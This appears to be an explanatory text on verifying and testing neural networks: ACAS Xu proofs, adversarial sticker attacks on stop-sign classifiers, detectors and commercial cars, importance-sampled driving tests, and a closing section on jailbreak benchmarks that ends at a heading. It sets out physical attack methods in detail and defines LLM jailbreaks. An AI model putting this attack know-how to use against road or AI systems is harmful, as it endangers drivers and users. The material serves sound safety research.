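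Katz and colleagues tested five encounters on one network. For three, they proved robustness at every budget up to 0.1. For the other two, the largest safe budget lay between 0.025 and 0.05. Proofs took much longer at larger budgets. For one encounter, the time rose from 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01 to 4 hours at 0.1. They also defined a global version of robustness, which requires similar scores for any two inputs that are close together. Checking it involves running two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could prove it only for small networks.

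### Splitting cases on ReLUs

Without the ReLUs, a network would be a set of linear equations, and the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, could check a property quickly. Each ReLU adds two cases to check. If its input is positive, it is active and passes the input through unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

A network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons shows how a proof by cases works. The first neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$, the second outputs $\max(0,-x)$, and the network adds them, so its output is the absolute value of $x$. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, a prover considers every combination of states:

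| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | $0\le x\le1$ | $x$, at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | $-1\le x\le0$ | $-x$, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | $x=0$ | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | $x=0$ | 0 |

No case allows an output above 1, so the property holds. With 300 ReLUs, however, there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, postpones the choice as long as possible. It treats a neuron's sum and its output as separate quantities that may temporarily be inconsistent, and fixes the inconsistencies one at a time. Suppose it has to find an $x$ between 0 and 1 for which the network above outputs at least 0.5.

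1. Reluplex starts with every quantity at zero.
2. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the addition correct, it also raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's sum is still 0, which contradicts its output, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. This sum equals $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's sum becomes −0.5. The second neuron's output of 0 is then correct, and all the conditions hold.

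Reluplex found an answer here without splitting. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates the property, which holds if the search rules out every possibility. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, and if a neuron's sum can no longer be negative, its ReLU must be active. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest. The 41 successful proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

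General-purpose solvers did much worse. Katz and colleagues tested several on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved three and the logic solver Z3 solved none.

### Passing ranges through the network

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a program that works without a solver. It passes the whole range of each input through the network layer by layer to get a range that is certain to contain every output. If nothing in that range violates the property, the property holds.

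The computed range can be far too wide. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network in which one neuron computes $2x$, another computes $-x$, and the output is their sum. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, the first neuron's range is $[0,2]$ and the second's is $[-1,0]$, so adding these ranges gives $[-1,2]$. But an output of −1 would need $x$ to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other. ReluVal keeps the formulas as long as possible, simplifies $2x-x$ to $x$, and gets the exact range $[0,1]$.

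This works only until a formula reaches a ReLU whose sum could be positive or negative. In the absolute-value network with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, both sums can have either sign, so ReluVal replaces the formulas with ranges. Each neuron's output lies in $[0,1]$, so ReluVal can only bound their total by $[0,2]$, which is too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 1. ReluVal then cuts the input range in half. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so the total lies in $[0,1]$. The other half gives the same range, which completes the proof.

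Reluplex splits on the states of 300 neurons, while ReluVal splits the ranges of the network's five inputs. ReluVal uses bounds on the network's gradient to choose the input that most influences the output, and it can check the resulting pieces on several processor cores at once. This approach suits networks with few inputs, because splitting every pixel of an image would produce far too many pieces.

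### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues reported the results below for Reluplex. The times come from the later comparison by Wang and colleagues, who ran both programs.

| Property | Reluplex result | Reluplex time | ReluVal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Holds for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | Over 123 hours | 4.1 hours |
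| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst score | Holds for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 34 hours | 33 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Holds for 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | Holds for 42 | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Holds | 6.4 hours | 4 minutes |
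| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Holds | 61 hours | 47 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | Over 24 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Counterexample | 12 hours | 40 seconds |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | Holds | 32 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Holds | 6.6 hours | 11 seconds |

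Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Wang and colleagues added five properties of their own and report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. The speedup ranged from almost none on property 2 to more than 24,000 times on one of the new properties. Adding up the times for all fifteen properties gives about 49 hours for ReluVal and at least 420 for Reluplex, a factor of 8.5.

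A counterexample shows only that a network violates a property, so a person still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. The two properties with counterexamples needed different responses. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, because the network's output differed from the original table's, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. For property 2, the engineers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away.

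Wang and colleagues found that two of the 35 counterexamples to property 2 were false, and traced them to rounding errors in Reluplex, which uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Anyone can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's arithmetic does not guarantee correct results. ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can widen a range but never narrow it.

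Wang and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on 40 ACAS Xu properties known to have counterexamples. The attack found counterexamples for 24 of the properties when started from 50 random inputs, but for only 6 when started from 10. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40. An engineer who relied on the attack would have wrongly concluded that many of the properties held.

### Local proofs for images

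The inequalities for property 3 are short because every input has a physical meaning. A safety engineer would like to prove that an image classifier recognises every image of a pedestrian, but nobody can write down the set of those images as ranges of pixel values.

Research on adversarial attacks had produced a set that is easy to specify, the images within a perturbation budget of one labelled photograph. Wang and colleagues generalised this attacker model so that each input can have its own range and the required output can be any range of scores. They also describe the ACAS Xu properties in security terms, with an attacker who looks for an angle of approach at which the network gives fatal advice.

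They applied ReluVal to a handwritten-digit network with 98.28% accuracy on unaltered images. Of 1,000 random test images, they proved 956 safe when each pixel could change by up to 1 of 255 brightness levels, and 721 when it could change by up to 2. At 5 levels, they could prove almost none safe. The paper's introduction reports 39.4% of 5,000 images proved safe at up to 5 levels, which appears to combine the results for 1,000 images at five brightness limits. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked digits with changes of up to 64 levels.

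Such proofs give a robust accuracy that no later attack can lower, provided that the verifier is correct. The share of test images for which a verifier proves the correct answer throughout the budget is the network's *certified accuracy*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for CIFAR-10 networks whose developer trained them to make proofs easier:

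| Network | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, while MeanSparse, the top network in Bunzel's comparison, classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is also far more accurate on ordinary images, so a developer who wants proofs has to accept many more errors on them.

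The unanswered cases can also make it unclear which network is better. At 2/255, CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, but if all the unanswered cases were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and CNN-7 72.62%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may mean only that it is harder to verify.

A few researchers have tried to specify sets of images broader than the small neighbourhood of one photograph. In one competition task, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The task's designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so that four numbers determine each picture: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a range of positions, as it does for ACAS Xu, but the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce. Another task covers real camera movements, but only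 tiny ones, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

### The scale of the 2026 competition

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020 to compare verifiers on the same questions and comparable hardware. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The 186 ACAS Xu questions come from the ten properties above, and each now has a time limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days to answer.

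The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. It classifies photographs with 150,528 pixel values each. The competition includes only 18 verification problems for it, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. Its inclusion does not mean that any tool can prove much about it. The competition includes only small versions of some newer designs. The vision transformers, which belong to the same family as current language models, have about 70,000 weights, and their designers removed layers to make verification feasible.

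Ladner and colleagues also had to guard against verifiers that give wrong answers. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see whether it is real. They cannot check a proof this way, so a false one may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Some tasks therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples or have answers the organisers already know. These checks matter even more because Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, did most of the work on the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months.

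### When the aircraft move

A correct proof of property 3 is little evidence that the network prevents collisions. The property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second if they are at the same height. Even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The network advises a turn, as the property requires, but far too late to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart, and engineers count anything closer as a near mid-air collision.

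To find out whether the networks prevent collisions, an engineer has to analyse them together with the aircraft's motion. The two form a *closed loop*, in which the advice changes the aircraft's course, the new position changes the next input, and the cycle repeats every second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this loop under favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

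They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded these earlier situations to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point, keeping only situations in which the advice would have led to the collision.
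4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In the second case they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

Because of the rounding, this method only needs to run the networks on a finite number of inputs, so the networks' size and design hardly matter. The rounding also changes the system slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision with the original networks. They usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the replay.

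In one case the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approaches from behind. The aircraft is already leaving the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into a collision that would not have happened without the system.

Random simulation finds some of these cases but misses the extremes. Under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each for aircraft at the same height and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, there was about one collision in every 14 batches. The fastest advised aircraft in these collisions was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964. The simulations drew speeds and directions uniformly rather than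 from an operational profile, so these counts do not show how often collisions would occur in real traffic.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a smaller range of conditions. Under their assumptions, the version of the system with rounded inputs never leads to a collision if the advised aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, but engineers could install the rounded version, which behaves like a large table.

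Proofs about the networks alone are still useful, since checking property 8 exposed a fault that needed correcting. But each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, and a collision results from a sequence of advice together with the speeds of two aircraft. To show that the system is safe, engineers also need a separate argument about how the aircraft move, which requires further assumptions. Bak and Tran, for example, assume in their proof that the intruder flies straight. They point out that a faster intruder can defeat the system by manoeuvring to cause a collision, so no proof could cover such an attacker over the full range of speeds.

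## Altered stop signs and simulated traffic in driving tests

Researchers mostly test driving systems by experiment and simulation because the drivers, pedestrians and signs that a car meets can't be described in a few equations, unlike the motion of two aircraft. Some alter road signs and check whether a camera system misreads them. Others fill a simulated road with vehicles that behave dangerously and calculate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

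### Stickers on a stop sign

The attacks on CIFAR-10 change an image after the camera has recorded it. Someone at the roadside can change only the sign, and has no control over the distance, angle or light in which a passing camera sees it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built this variation into the attack. Their method, RP2, searches for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

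$$\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert+\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X}\Big[L\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where stickers may go and 0 elsewhere, and the first term keeps the pattern small. The second, a "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term averages the loss over photographs $x_i$ of the sign in different conditions. Here $T_i$ distorts the pattern to match each view, and $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants, such as a speed limit of 45. The attacker therefore looks for the stickers with the worst average effect over many views, much as a tester averages over an operational profile.

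Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first searching for changes across the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then limited the stickers to those places and shaped them like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained, one on 17 kinds of US road sign and the other on German road signs with US stop signs added. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the driving test, they filmed each sign with a phone on a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

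| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each percentage for a fixed position comes from only 15 photographs, so 66.7% means 10 of 15. The classifier still classified the sign as "stop" in four of the other five.

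A more serious limitation is that Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures roughly at random instead, the abstract stickers made the US classifier report the intended speed limit in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. The classifiers still misread the sign in some way in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

### The objection that a car keeps moving

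An approaching car sees a sign from many distances. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an attack would work at only some of them. A car could then take a majority vote over successive frames and read the sign correctly.

Lu and colleagues printed stop signs altered by three standard pixel attacks and photographed them from two distances. From half a metre, the object detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%. They concluded that distance had destroyed the pattern. But at 1.5 metres the detector missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to show an effect. Another attack, computed against a sign classifier, worked better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre.

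They also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera that recorded two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest.

These experiments used attacks that were not designed to work at different distances, so they did not test RP2. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) then tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the stickered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

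The difference arises because a detector, unlike a classifier, receives a whole scene and has to find each object, draw a box around it and name it. Its boxes are rarely exact, so the sticker pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time. Cropping by hand removes this variation, and resizing every crop to 32 by 32 pixels also removes most of the effect of distance. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

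That changed within about two months. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of the same researchers, described physical objects that fooled both detectors, although the changes had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted RP2 to make a detector miss a stop sign. YOLO's second version divides a picture into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. The new loss is the highest probability of a stop sign in any of these 1,805 boxes, and the attack succeeds when this falls below the detection threshold. The search also varies the sign's size and position in the scene.

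| Attack | Detector | Frames without a detected sign, indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster computed for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The attack worked at distances of up to 30 feet. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 feet to stop, even if it reacts instantly. To make such a car run the stop sign, the attack would also have to hide the sign from further away.

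### Four commercial cars

A car's response also depends on how it combines its detections, and many systems do this by tracking an object from frame to frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but not impossible. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, but until recently such tests covered one car model at a time.

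Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They could not inspect the cars' networks, so they computed the stickers using two public networks instead. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

Of the four cars, two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one recognising both. Wang and colleagues tested these five combinations of car and sign with three attack methods and two public networks, trying each of the 30 set-ups three times. Two set-ups worked every time and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over from one academic network to another. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition.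 One used RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three methods, at 18.9%. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper but failed on all four cars here.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too confident, because they tested one model from each of four brands but count every car sold by five.

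They also found that three of the four cars remember signs. When they showed a car a sign for one second, hid the sign for a minute and then drove past the spot, the car still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, but making a false sign appear takes only one success.

Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 63.5% of the time, as the stickers did outdoors, would have a $0.635^{10}$, or about 1%, chance of hiding it all ten times. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time would have a $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller. Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less when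 they took memory into account, even for attackers with full knowledge of the network.

However, memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that failed had memory. Differences between the public networks and the cars' own networks may matter more.

Some researchers attack the driving decision itself. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) computed a single faint pattern for each driving video to change both the steering and the speed a network chooses. For three networks, the average steering error ranged from 3.54 to 29.2 degrees. They present the method as a way of testing, but they used recorded videos, in which a wrong turn does not change the next frame. So the results do not show whether the car would have corrected itself or left the road.

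### Sampling dangerous traffic and correcting for it

The success rate of sticker attacks on stop signs does not measure how often a car would crash. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a company that would accept at most one accident caused by its car in 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without such an accident to show this with 95% confidence.

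*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary traffic, and let $C(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 if it does not. The tester draws situations from another distribution $Q$, which favours dangerous ones. The crash rate is

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,C(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[W(x)\,C(x)\big],\qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

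The weight $W$ is the *likelihood ratio*. The tester estimates $p$ by adding up the weights of all the crashes and dividing by the number of tests. The estimate is *unbiased* (its average over many repetitions equals $p$) as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every situation in which a crash can happen.

For example, suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million. If the tester makes the other driver cut in on half of all trips, each such trip has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 10,000 tests there will be about 5,000 sharp cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is $50\times0.0002/10{,}000$, which is also one in a million. Without the extra cut-ins, the tester would need 50 million trips to see 50 crashes.

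### Learning from weaker versions of the same driver

The tester has to know which situations are dangerous before choosing $Q$, but a good driving system fails too rarely to reveal them. Uesato and colleagues used data from the system's training, because earlier versions fail more often than the final one, and often in similar ways. They trained a network $f(x)$ on those failures to predict the probability that the system will fail from starting situation $x$.

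To search for a failure, the tester draws many ordinary starting situations, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the system fails. Uesato and colleagues tried this method on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table gives the median number of runs before the first failure, over five trained systems for each task.

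| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid had trained for 300,000 runs. Its failure rate was one in 110,000, so a tester would need about 330,000 random runs, more than in training, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A simple alternative was to repeat the situations that had caused failures in training, but this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure.

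The same predictor can guide an estimate of the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues show that the best choice of $Q$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$ if $f$ is accurate. If the system fails in 1% of cases in one situation and 0.01% in another, the first is a hundred times as risky, but the tester should increase its share of the tests only ten times as much as the second's. Testing only the riskiest situations would leave too little information about the others.

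An inaccurate $f$ makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, provided that $f$ is never zero where failures can occur. A finite series of tests can still give an estimate that is too low. If the finished system fails in a way that its earlier versions never did, $f$ may be tiny for the situations that cause the failure, and the tester may never sample them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient when the finished system's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

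### Vehicles that turn hostile for a moment

A few numbers can describe a racing track, but traffic involves many vehicles that each make a new decision every second. Importance sampling works badly if the tester changes all of these decisions, because each test's weight is the product of one ratio per changed decision. If the ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the variance of the product is $1.1^k-1$ for $k$ decisions, which is 0.33 for three decisions and almost 14,000 for a hundred. A few tests with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate.

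Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by changing very few decisions. Most serious crashes involve few vehicles and happen quickly. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in traffic came from crashes of one or two vehicles. Their simulation of a motorway therefore works as follows:

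1. Every second, each surrounding vehicle can change lane to the left or right or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration. Recordings of human drivers supply the probability of each choice for the vehicle's current speed and distances.
2. The program estimates how dangerous each choice would be for the car under test, using a simple substitute model of that car.
3. If no choice is dangerous, every vehicle draws from its natural probabilities, and the weight of the test does not change.
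4. At a critical moment, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger draws from altered probabilities that favour dangerous choices. The program multiplies the weight by the natural probability of the choice and divides it by the altered one.
5. If the car crashes, the program adds the final weight to the total.

If a driver would naturally cut in with probability 0.001 and the program raises this to 0.2, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.005. Staying in lane multiplies it by $0.999/0.8$, or about 1.25.

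*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-built rule for altering the probabilities with a neural network that learns from simulated crashes. Training uses only the critical moments, because nearly all the data from ordinary traffic contain no danger and obscure the few useful examples. In one experiment, where the network was trained only to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while an identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

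When the test is meant to estimate a crash rate, training rewards the network for reducing the variance of the estimate rather than for causing as many crashes as possible. It does this by giving the network a penalty for each crash that grows with the crash's weight. Feng and colleagues also tried training the network only on traffic that it controlled itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

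They compared ordinary and altered traffic on a two-lane motorway, with tests of 400 metres each:

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test | $1.58\times10^{-7}$ | $3.21\times10^{-3}$ |
| Tests needed for the same precision | $1.9\times10^{8}$ | $9.1\times10^{4}$ |

Crashes are 20,000 times more frequent in the altered traffic, but it needs only about 2,100 times fewer tests because the crashes have different weights. In ordinary traffic, the required precision takes about 30 crashes. If all the crashes in altered traffic had the same weight, 30 would be enough there too, and about 9,400 tests would produce them. The unequal weights raise the requirement to nearly 300 crashes, which takes 91,000 tests.

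The gain was similar at a simulated roundabout, where the number of tests fell from 8.91 million to 3,760. Feng and colleagues report gains of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments. They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased", meaning that it agrees on average with the simulation of ordinary traffic. If that simulation is wrong about real roads, the faster estimate is wrong by the same amount. In the 2021 model, which uses recordings from motorways in daylight and dry weather, all vehicles decide independently and complete every lane change within a second. More tests would make the estimated crash rate more precise but would not show how the car behaves on a wet road at night.

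### Crashes that no car could avoid

A sufficiently aggressive opponent can make any car crash. Suppose the car under test is travelling at 30 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane at 20. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it closes the gap by

$$10\times0.5+\frac{10^2}{2\times8}=11.25\ \text{metres}$$

before the speeds match. If the other vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead, every car with these brakes and this reaction time will hit it unless it can swerve. If the gap is 15 metres, a crash is a fault in the car. The same problem arises with image labels when an attack changes the correct answer.

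One response is to keep the opponents realistic. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) trains them to imitate human drivers and reports that its search is 44% more efficient than a baseline. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* lets the tester set how hostile the opponents are, so that two cars can face the same difficulty. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because real drivers also sometimes cut in 10 metres ahead.

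Feng and colleagues weight crashes by how often they would happen in ordinary traffic, which partly addresses the problem of unavoidable crashes. This is right for a comparison with human drivers, who also get hit by others through no fault of their own. But a developer who wants to know what to repair needs to separate the avoidable crashes from the rest. The developer could put a careful reference driver in the same situation and count a fault only if that driver avoids the crash. Uesato and colleagues did not face this difficulty, because their racing car had no opponents and could hit only the walls.

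The tests are also hard to compare. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that researchers have no agreed definition of how aggressive a test is. By some common measures, such as how hard the other vehicles accelerate, a robot can pass the more aggressive test and fail the milder one. Weng and colleagues propose comparing tests by the set of situations in which the robot is probably safe in each test.

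They also prove that if a tester knows nothing about the robot, favouring dangerous-looking situations finds failures no faster on average than any other way of sampling the same situations. The proof assumes that every conceivable way of responding is equally likely, including a car that drives perfectly at a gap of 5 metres and crashes on an empty road, which is unrealistic. The theorem suggests that the large gains come from knowledge about how cars fail, and may shrink for a car that fails in unusual ways. In the only check they describe, Feng and colleagues reused the same altered traffic, without retraining it, on a second driving model and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests.

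### How often cars crash and how often anyone attacks them

Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average US drivers at $1.9\times10^{-6}$ per mile, or one crash in about 530,000 miles. For automated cars, they cite California's 2021 reports, in which the best systems had one *disengagement* in about 50,000 miles. A disengagement means that the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. They conclude that automated cars were still much less safe than people, but the comparison does not support this because most disengagements need not have ended in a crash. Feng and colleagues mention that critics consider the disengagement figure biased. The 2021 figure is also too old to describe the cars on the road in 2026.

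The sticker experiments measure how often an attack works when researchers carry it out. They do not provide a comparable rate per mile, which would also require the number of signs that people have altered as attacks. Ordinary graffiti on signs is common, but it lacks the computed pattern. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) adds that an attacker has to alter each sign separately and that people can see the changes, and it proposes a sticker on the camera lens instead.

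By a rough estimate, attackers would have to alter about one stop sign in 900 to cause as many crashes per mile as average drivers have now. This assumes that a car misses one altered sign in six, because attacks worked in 2 of the 12 stop-sign set-ups tested by Wang and colleagues. It also assumes that a car passes one stop sign per mile and crashes 1% of the times it misses one. The 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the result by the same factor.

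The simulated crash rate cannot account for attacks that use altered stop signs. Recorded traffic contains almost no signs with stickers computed to fool a network, so the simulation gives these signs a probability close to zero and they have almost no weight in the crash rate.

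## Safety and jailbreak benchmarks for language models

Ordinary users and attackers can both type anything into a language model they have access to. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt built to make a model give an output it is trained to refuse. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and universities, runs the AILuminate benchmarks, which test the same models on the same requests with and without jailbreaks, and use the same judge for both.

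### Twelve hazards and five grades

The AILuminate safety benchmark covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Developers can practise on a public subset, but MLCommons keeps the official test prompts private. Each test consists of one prompt and one response. A group of language models judges whether the response violates a written standard, regardless of the user's intention.

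*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prompts imitate two kinds of user, one naive and one who knows the subject and asks explicitly. Neither uses tricks to get past a refusal. Every prompt touches on a hazard, and the categories have equal weight, so the result is an average over sensitive requests. A model that answers 20% of these prompts unsafely does not give unsafe answers in 20% of its conversations. To calculate the share of conversations with unsafe answers, a tester would also need the operational profile.

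The grade depends mainly on how a model compares with a reference model. The last column gives the boundaries that MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* used.

| Grade | Unsafe responses relative to the reference model | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | – | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
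| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |

These boundaries imply that the reference model answered about 15.4% of the prompts unsafely. A model can therefore earn a "Good" while answering more than one in five sensitive prompts unsafely. A buyer can conclude from the grade that the model is typical of its time, but not that it is safe enough for a particular use.

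### The resilience gap

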